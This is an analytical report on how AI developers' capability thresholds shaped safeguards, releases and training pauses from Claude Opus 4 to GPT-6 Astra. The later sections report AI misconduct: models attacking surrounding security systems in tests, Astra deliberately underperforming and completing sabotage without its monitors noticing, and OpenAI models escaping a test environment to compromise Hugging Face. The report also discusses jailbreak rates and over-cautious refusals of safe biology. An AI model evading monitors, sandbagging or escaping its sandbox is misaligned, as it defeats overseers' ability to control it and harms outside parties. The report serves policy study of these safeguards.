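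The rule also does not specify how much doubt is too much. Opus 4.6 was well into the zone of doubt for Anthropic's next biological threshold, then called CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The automated tests were largely saturated, so the company relied mainly on tests involving people. In a trial of creative biology, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a trial on virology protocols, groups with the model made significantly fewer critical errors, but the model still produced errors that made protocols unworkable. Red-teamers found it useful for summarising research and brainstorming but less reliable on new problems, partly because it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

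Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that the case for ruling this out was less clear than it would like, and that it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers, partly because it could not get some of the relevant information. A strict reader of the precautionary rule could say that, with this much doubt, Anthropic should have acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. A more lenient reader could reply that no company can remove all doubt and that the failed protocols were good evidence that the model had not crossed it.

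Precaution is also easier when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had built its ASL-3 protections for biology, so treating another model as though it needed them took relatively little extra work. The company says it may examine a threshold in less detail once the right protections are in place. Version 2.2 had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards it expected CBRN-4 to require. If Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed CBRN-4, it would have had to specify and build those safeguards. Acting on the same amount of doubt would therefore have taken much more work, though this does not show that the missing safeguards influenced the decision.

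### What a large laboratory trial could settle

The obvious way out of the zone is to test whether a model helps people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

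The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received no protocols or training in the techniques. The main measure of success was completing three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

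Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the central sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the others), and they did so about six days sooner. The proportion of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

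Too few people completed the sequence for the main comparison to reveal much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, the rate with AI was more than double the rate without it. If the true rate in the internet group were 6.6%, a trial would need about 640 people, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling by the usual statistical conventions. That is more than four times as many people as took part.

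After seeing how low the completion rates were, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Because they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than one they had. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The assistance could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter, had no effect, or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that it helped at all was 85.5%.

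Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a twofold uplift. The best estimate is well below two, but the interval extends above it. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a probability of about 13% that the true uplift was at least twofold. The developer could not prove that its model was above the threshold, nor could it show with 95% confidence that the model was below it. On the same evidence, the precautionary rule would therefore require safeguards, while a rule that waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold would not.

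The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make the danger look smaller or larger. Many participants were not skilled at using the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded a picture for analysis. A determined attacker might practise more or use better tools. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to acquire materials in secret. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

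### Old evidence and new models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants could use it only for the last two weeks. By the time the results were public, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Some of the delay is hard to avoid. The researchers needed ethical approval, volunteers, eight weeks in the laboratory, and time to analyse the results, while developers were releasing new models every few months. A developer that waited for a similar trial of every model might hold each one back for most of a year, but without waiting it would have to decide using evidence about an older model.

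Developers can use the older evidence by comparing the two models on automated tests. If they score about the same, the trial result probably applies to both. Anthropic used this reasoning to connect an earlier version of Opus 4.6 to the final one. If the new model scores much higher, its uplift may be larger too, but nobody knows by how much. Even matching scores are less reassuring when the tests are saturated, because two models with full marks can differ greatly in how much they help someone in a laboratory.

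Anthropic did not run new uplift trials or expert red-teaming in biology for Opus 5. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable in this area than Mythos 5, an earlier model it had already judged to be below the threshold for help with novel weapons. The automated tests did not support this ranking. On a task of designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, Opus 5 on average beat three-quarters of 57 specialists, and overall it did slightly better than Mythos 5.

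Anthropic's argument that Opus 5 was weaker depended partly on a small experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and carry out a project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was a poor substitute for the scarce experts that a weapons team would need.

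This is relevant evidence because the experiment resembled a real research project more closely than an exam does. But there were only three runs, and the model worked alone. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that a skilled user would step in when the model got stuck. The threshold concerns a well-funded team using the model, and the team could presumably tell it to stop checking and finish the designs.

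The comparison also makes the decision about Opus 5 depend on an earlier, uncertain one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls the finding on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. If that finding was wrong for Mythos 5, Opus 5 could be slightly weaker and still be above the threshold.

### When the model does the developer's own work

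Short tests of AI research skill have saturated too, and Anthropic increasingly relies on what its staff think. Thresholds for AI research ought to be easier to judge than others, because the research is legal and a developer's staff can try the model on it every day in their own work.

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model's scores had roughly reached the limit that the company had set for ruling this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might already be close, given powerful enough tools.

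A unanimous answer from 16 people is less conclusive than it sounds. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be consistent with as many as one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The respondents also had to imagine how the model would perform with software that didn't exist yet. But they knew the job and had used the model, so they had information that no set of short tasks could provide. The survey question covered the whole job, which requires a new researcher to plan, notice mistakes and work with colleagues over several weeks.

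Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard that the AI research threshold would require, because it wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed the threshold. This was another precautionary activation, feasible because the threshold required only such a report and the ASL-3 security that Anthropic already had. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought the process was breaking down and could not be trusted to get the right answer for Opus 5.

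Anthropic also acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, often under time pressure, to fix the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle interfere with its own assessment this way. Anthropic found no evidence of such aims and did not consider the risk significant, but it expects the problem to grow as staff accept more code that they do not fully understand.

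When Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it was using its newer threshold, which a model can meet by replacing the whole research staff at a competitive cost or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Opus 5 exceeded the highest human standard on all but two of the automated research tasks. For example, it made a piece of code run 449 times faster on a task where Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still publishes these scores for comparison but no longer uses them to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

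Anthropic judged whether Opus 5 could replace its researchers mostly from its staff's experience of using the model before release. The staff did not find it close to being able to do their jobs, especially the more senior jobs. For a less capable model, the company could rely on a comparison with another model instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the model had not crossed the research threshold, because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test.

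The other way to meet the threshold was a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Anthropic used two kinds of evidence to check for this. One was an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single number, which the company can track over time to see whether its best models are improving faster than before. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error, and both scores were above the earlier trend. Anthropic did not see a further acceleration in the Opus 5 result, but it said the evidence was not conclusive. The index also cannot show why progress has sped up, since more computing power or better human ideas could have the same effect.

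The second kind of evidence was internal measures, including estimates of productivity and of how much research work involves AI. Anthropic concluded from these that AI was substantially speeding up some well-defined tasks but had not doubled the overall pace of its work. Most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work, with less in deciding what to research. The company also argued that its staff would have adopted Opus 5 more widely if it had been a big practical advance.

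Such a conclusion can depend on how the company thinks its researchers spent their time before they used AI. In an invented example, engineering takes up 60% of the time needed for a research project, and AI makes engineering four times as fast without affecting the rest. The project then takes 40% + 15% = 55% of its former time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If engineering had taken up 70% of the time, the project would take 30% + 17.5% = 47.5%, and research would go 2.1 times as fast, which is above it. The AI is equally good in both cases, and the company may not know engineering's share to within ten percentage points.

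Anthropic publishes only part of its internal measures, for competitive reasons. Readers of the Opus 5 card can examine the task scores, which no longer affect the decision, but cannot check most of the evidence that does. METR has seen somewhat more. Anthropic gave it an unpublished document for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The document included an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. METR also used its own measurements of the software tasks that Claude models can complete. It later tested Fable 5, and Anthropic reported that the results were consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. An outside reviewer with such access can catch a poor argument or missing evidence, but still depends on the developer for information about what happens inside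 the company.

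## Which model releases have thresholds changed?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025 with different safeguards. Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2, like the model before it, while Opus 4 became Anthropic's first release under ASL-3. The two models are useful to compare because Anthropic also tested them under the same policy.

### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

The threshold, then called CBRN-3, resembled Anthropic's current one for known chemical and biological weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 both did better on related tests than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4's gains were modest and did not bring it near the threshold. Opus 4 did much better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions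 with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and applied ASL-3 under its precautionary rule. It kept testing after the launch and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if the results allowed.

The most visible addition was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, acceptable uses that came close to them, and plainly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly need help with long, failure-prone processes, over many conversations, so the company concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat the protections, rather than on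 hiding every sensitive fact. In its separate safeguards report, Anthropic said it was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a field.

Slower, more accurate classifiers scan past conversations for jailbreaks that the first set missed. A bounty programme pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against each one within days or weeks, partly by training them on many generated variations of the attack. Before the launch, the company ran the bounty on Sonnet 3.7 with the new classifiers attached. This and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found fixes for them. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

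ASL-3 also covers theft of the weights, and Anthropic added more than 100 security controls against it. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, for example, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 100 hours, during which the security team might notice. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary and not yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. The standard does not cover state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders shortly before the launch.

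Anthropic expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and to wrongly block some requests in a narrow range of traffic, but gave no figure for either. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard. In 2026, Anthropic said ASL-3 had been feasible at "reasonable costs" to the company. It announced no delay to Opus 4, so this release belongs at the second step of the scale, added safeguards.

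Anthropic had written down the response in advance and gave up some computing power and convenience to carry it out. It is harder to tell whether it would have done the same without the threshold. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stricter protections on its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they became mandatory and to practice improving them. Opus 4 would therefore probably have had the classifiers whatever its scores, which makes the contrast with Sonnet 4 weaker evidence that the tests mattered.

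The contrast is still evidence that the threshold mattered. Anthropic added the classifiers when it did because it expected its models to reach CBRN-3 soon, and it left them off a new model that it thought was well below that threshold. If it had mainly wanted to advertise its caution, it could have put them on both models, although the running costs would have been a reason not to.

### ChatGPT agent and the accumulation of small steps

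Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, explains why the company treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, the company's first at that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together take a model across the threshold.

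To meet the framework's requirement for safeguards before release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It also added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about biology and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic, including the model's exchanges with its tools. OpenAI can ban users who seek dangerous help and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

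OpenAI's High threshold concerned help for novices, but the biosecurity specialists it consulted also worried that experts might use the model to modify a known pathogen. OpenAI prepared for both risks before the launch, so both its threat modelling and its definition of High influenced what it built.

OpenAI published more about errors than Anthropic did. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have stopped, and 64.7% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. Specialists who attacked the system reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology. The company did not publish how much computing the monitoring requires. It said work on its biological safeguards had begun more than a year earlier, and it did not announce a delay.

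Outside testing led OpenAI to change ChatGPT agent before release. Over four rounds, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses. It thought the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

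This release also belongs at the second step, but it is weaker evidence than Opus 4 that the threshold was the cause, because the change in capability was small. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, written by a critic of the companies' safety claims, notes that the new model performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that the two models performed at roughly the same level on tasks that needed little searching. The agent did better on tasks that needed more, correctly answering four of ten very hard literature questions, against an average of 1.5 for o3. That could be a meaningful gain for an attacker who has trouble finding obscure papers, but OpenAI could also have applied the label to o3.

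The critic also pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that the High threshold required, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI's system card describes access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data in general terms, without a list like Anthropic's. Readers can therefore see the threshold's effect on misuse protections much better than its effect on the security of the model weights.

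OpenAI gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary label in August 2025, and later models in the series kept it. The safeguards already existed, as they did for Anthropic's later ASL-3 models, so these labels are weaker evidence that the threshold influenced the decision.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High label in cyber

OpenAI needed a different set of protections when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds", which are scores on three sets of tests that correspond to skills used in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High model but not sufficient, because the tests lack the defenders and distractions of a real network.

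The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, and OpenAI judged it to be below High. GPT-5.3-Codex matched it on professional hacking puzzles. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts. The difference was larger on simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor eight. The security company Irregular found that the new model still solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the new model had reached High.

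OpenAI's monitor now checked for dangerous cyber activity as well as biology. Accounts that triggered it repeatedly could lose access to the model's advanced abilities, and frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI could also send a flagged request to the older, less capable GPT-5.2, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*. These restrictions put this release at the third step, although anyone who logged in had the advanced abilities by default until the monitor flagged their activity.

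Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also withheld full access to the model through the API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products. These companies' software may send requests from thousands of people through one account, which makes it harder to find and stop a dangerous user. OpenAI planned to let the companies attach an identifier to each user's requests. Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*, which quotes a post from 23 February, shows that the model had reached Microsoft's platform by about the end of that month. Some customers therefore had a short wait, while subscribers could use the model from the first day.

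On test cases that OpenAI chose because they were hard, only 24.1% of the model responses the monitor flagged were actually high-risk or harmful, as were 37.1% of the user requests it flagged. These percentages do not describe ordinary traffic, and OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect a "very small portion" of that traffic. But false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 cybersecurity conversations is dangerous, and a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

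OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the safeguards might affect them while the company adjusted its classifiers. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on a personal blog, Vaughan (2026) described dozens of complaints from users whose legitimate programming had set off the monitor. Because these complaints are self-selected, they cannot show how common the problem was, but they confirm that the threshold caused problems for some customers.

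OpenAI also released the model knowing that people could defeat part of the protection. In 1,375 hours, its red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the monitor and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained prohibited answers to 77.8% of requests. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found were "not blocking", because the monitor was only one layer of defence, and said it would fix them later. That decision may have been reasonable, but it depended heavily on the company's own view of what was sufficient, since the framework did not specify how many jailbreaks would stop a launch.

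The High cyber label had less effect on how OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cyber. It said it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability for which it had no robust test. Under OpenAI's reading, which later drew a legal complaint, the requirement did not apply to internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact, which it said would not have been adequate protection if the requirement had applied.

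There is fairly good evidence that the threshold was one cause of the measures OpenAI applied to the public release. OpenAI had set the High threshold in April 2025, accepted inconvenience to paying customers, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex differently from a predecessor with similar scores on two of the three tests. Commercial and legal worries about helping hackers could have led to some of the same measures, but they do not explain as well why OpenAI introduced all of them with the first model to pass all three tests.

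### Google's warnings and Anthropic's paired models

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each CCL, similar to Anthropic's early-warning level for AI research. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cyber CCL but not the CCL itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, though this concerned future models more than the one it was releasing. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released the model with protections it described as precautionary and continued to assess whether the model had reached the CCL.

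The effect of such a warning is hard to check from outside. If Google speeds up its work on cyber safeguards by three months, no release date changes, and outsiders cannot see the original schedule.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described in a single system card in June 2026, share a model but have different safeguards. A capability threshold alone cannot explain that difference, because their underlying abilities are the same. Anthropic also had to decide who should have access and under what conditions. Safeguards had already differed between users of the same product under the exemptions for Opus 4 and the Trusted Access programme.

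Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons did not require the split either, because the company had judged the model to be below it. Some of the protections may come from the precautions Claude models already had against helping with known weapons, but the split is weaker evidence of a threshold's influence than the release of Opus 4 is.

OpenAI now gives some of its specialised models their own classifications. Its *Cybersecurity checks* page for API customers lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and warns that the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Mythos Preview.

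| Release | Finding | What the developer added | Reported cost | Effect on launch | Step | Evidence that the threshold was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out CBRN-3 | Classifiers, bug bounty, over 100 security controls | Moderate extra computing, some false alarms | No announced delay | 2 | Fairly strong, though Anthropic chose the safeguards before it had the results |
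| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology | Two-stage monitor, bans, bug bounty | Over a third of alarms false on hard cases | No announced delay | 2 | Moderate, because o3 had similar abilities and no such label |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Cyber alert threshold | More testing, faster work on safeguards | None found | No announced delay | Between 1 and 2 | Moderate for planning, weak for the release |
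| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Early warning for weapons | Precautionary protections | None found | No announced delay | 2 | Moderate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High in cyber | Cyber monitor, rerouting, identity checks | Most alarms false on hard cases | Full API access came later | 3, and briefly 4 for API customers | Fairly strong for public release, weak for internal use |
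| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Different safeguards on a shared model | None found | No announced delay | At least 2 | Weak |

### Releases with late or incomplete reports

Other launches are harder to place in the table because the developer had not published its assessment when the model launched. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. The first version was short and included little about dangerous capabilities. According to TechCrunch, Google said that it considered the release experimental, planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, and had already carried out safety tests.

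The answer depends on what counts as a release. If a developer calls a model experimental but lets many people use it, they can misuse it before the developer publishes evidence about its risks. This delay matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was later found to have reached a cyber alert threshold, which outsiders could not have known when they first got access.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent eight days after Grok 4 and published its threshold decision, test results and known weaknesses the same day, so competition did not make a timely report impossible.

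Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card. It described its tests for help with chemical and biological weapons but published no scores that a reader could compare with a threshold. For cyberattacks, it concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. Meta also let people download the weights, which could limit the safeguards available if a model crossed a threshold. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic noted that a model might be unable to pass the required red-teaming if the developer released its weights, because users could probably remove the protections with further training. A classifier on the developer's servers would not protect copies run elsewhere. A company that publishes weights may therefore have to choose between withholding them and accepting the risk.

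None of these cases proves that a developer skipped its tests or ignored a threshold, but outsiders lack most of the evidence they would need to decide whether the threshold had any effect. A report published weeks after a release can show whether the model was below the cutoff, but users and governments can't use it to object beforehand.

### Whether the safeguards or the label came first

For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the developer announced the precautionary label and the completed safeguards together. A sceptic could say that the companies built the safeguards they wanted and decided that a model needed them only once they were ready. If the safeguards had been unfinished, a developer would have had a strong reason to judge the same ambiguous test results to be below the threshold, because a higher classification would have blocked the launch.

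The companies describe the same sequence as successful planning. In 2026, Anthropic said its policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. OpenAI said it had expanded its work with biosecurity experts because it expected its models to reach the High threshold. Red-teamers began testing GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor in December 2025, using earlier models. If a threshold makes a developer prepare in time, the safeguards should be ready at launch, so their readiness fits both accounts.

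The developers' account is more convincing about why they built the safeguards than about why they applied the label. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for protection against persistent misuse and against theft by criminal groups, and the company built systems for both that used computing power and staff time and inconvenienced customers. OpenAI's monitors closely follow the categories in its framework, with one set for biology and another for cyber, which it introduced when a model met the cyber tests. Concern for reputation and fear of liability probably contributed, but alone they would not lead a company to build these particular protections in this order.

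The sceptical account is more convincing about when OpenAI applies the High label. ChatGPT agent was only slightly more capable than o3 in most of the biological tests, and OpenAI argued that small steps had accumulated without identifying the step at which High should begin. If the company had not finished the monitor by July 2025, the framework would have allowed it to call the agent another minor improvement on models it had already judged to be below the threshold, though nothing in the public record shows that it would have done so.

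Dated internal records could help to settle this if they showed, for example, that a safety team asked for money for a monitor because of the threshold, or that managers moved a launch when a test result came in. The published reports contain little evidence of this kind. In one of the few statements that give the order of events, Anthropic said it chose ASL-3 for its next major model after launching Sonnet 3.7. By this account, it decided to add safeguards before the finding about Opus 4. That order supports the view that the threshold shaped Anthropic's plans, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if Opus 4 had reached the same scores a few months before the classifiers were ready.

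## When developers paused training or withheld a model, was a threshold the reason?

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI did not yet have safeguards to match the new result. It published the finding the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

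This case is the clearest test of whether a threshold can interrupt a developer's work. OpenAI had already written that Critical models need safeguards during development, and it announced the finding almost four weeks before it released the model. But it also had another reason for caution, because some of its other models had attacked an outside company's systems only weeks earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

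Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for the risk of cyberattacks, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do so during training.

Reports differ on how much the framework required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level while the company worked out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's response was closer to Axios' description, since the company continued any Astra work that met the new requirements.

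Those requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent by using software tools. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

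OpenAI also disclosed two larger interruptions that day. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI, the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so this hold did not necessarily delay the version it was about to release.

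On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. It had labelled ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, but this time it found that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also defeated the protections of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

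OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme.

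OpenAI had prepared for people misusing the model and for the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra turned down 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. To check for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, while Astra never attempted one.

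OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI therefore needed monitoring more for Astra than for any earlier model, but could rely on it less. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

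OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not give the original release date. The model came out 28 days after the company decided it could not rule out Critical, so that finding cannot have delayed the release by more than four weeks. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing anyway.

### What the monitoring cost

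OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored (running the model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the model seems to have violated a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

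A safeguard that lets work continue can delay a team more than a short pause. Suppose a team has a fixed number of chips and uses them only for monitored inference. With a 20% overhead, ten weeks of work takes twelve. By then, the monitoring has delayed the team as much as the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and the delay continues to grow. Real training also includes work that this monitoring doesn't slow, and OpenAI said the overhead varied a lot between workloads.

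When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to all customer use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this had a "significant compute cost" but does not give a figure.

### Separating the threshold from the incident

In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages. The company was already restricting its research when it received the Astra result.

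OpenAI's explanations of what followed vary in emphasis. On 18 August, it gave both the incident and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

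The Critical threshold cannot explain why OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, because OpenAI had rated Sol only at High. The Hugging Face breach can explain the requirement. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

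After 7 August, OpenAI added a requirement to monitor all of Astra's inference with tools, which would include staff using it to write code. The timing and scope of this requirement suggest that the threshold was the reason for it. The same is true of the pause on Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and of the limits on Astra's advanced cyber functions.

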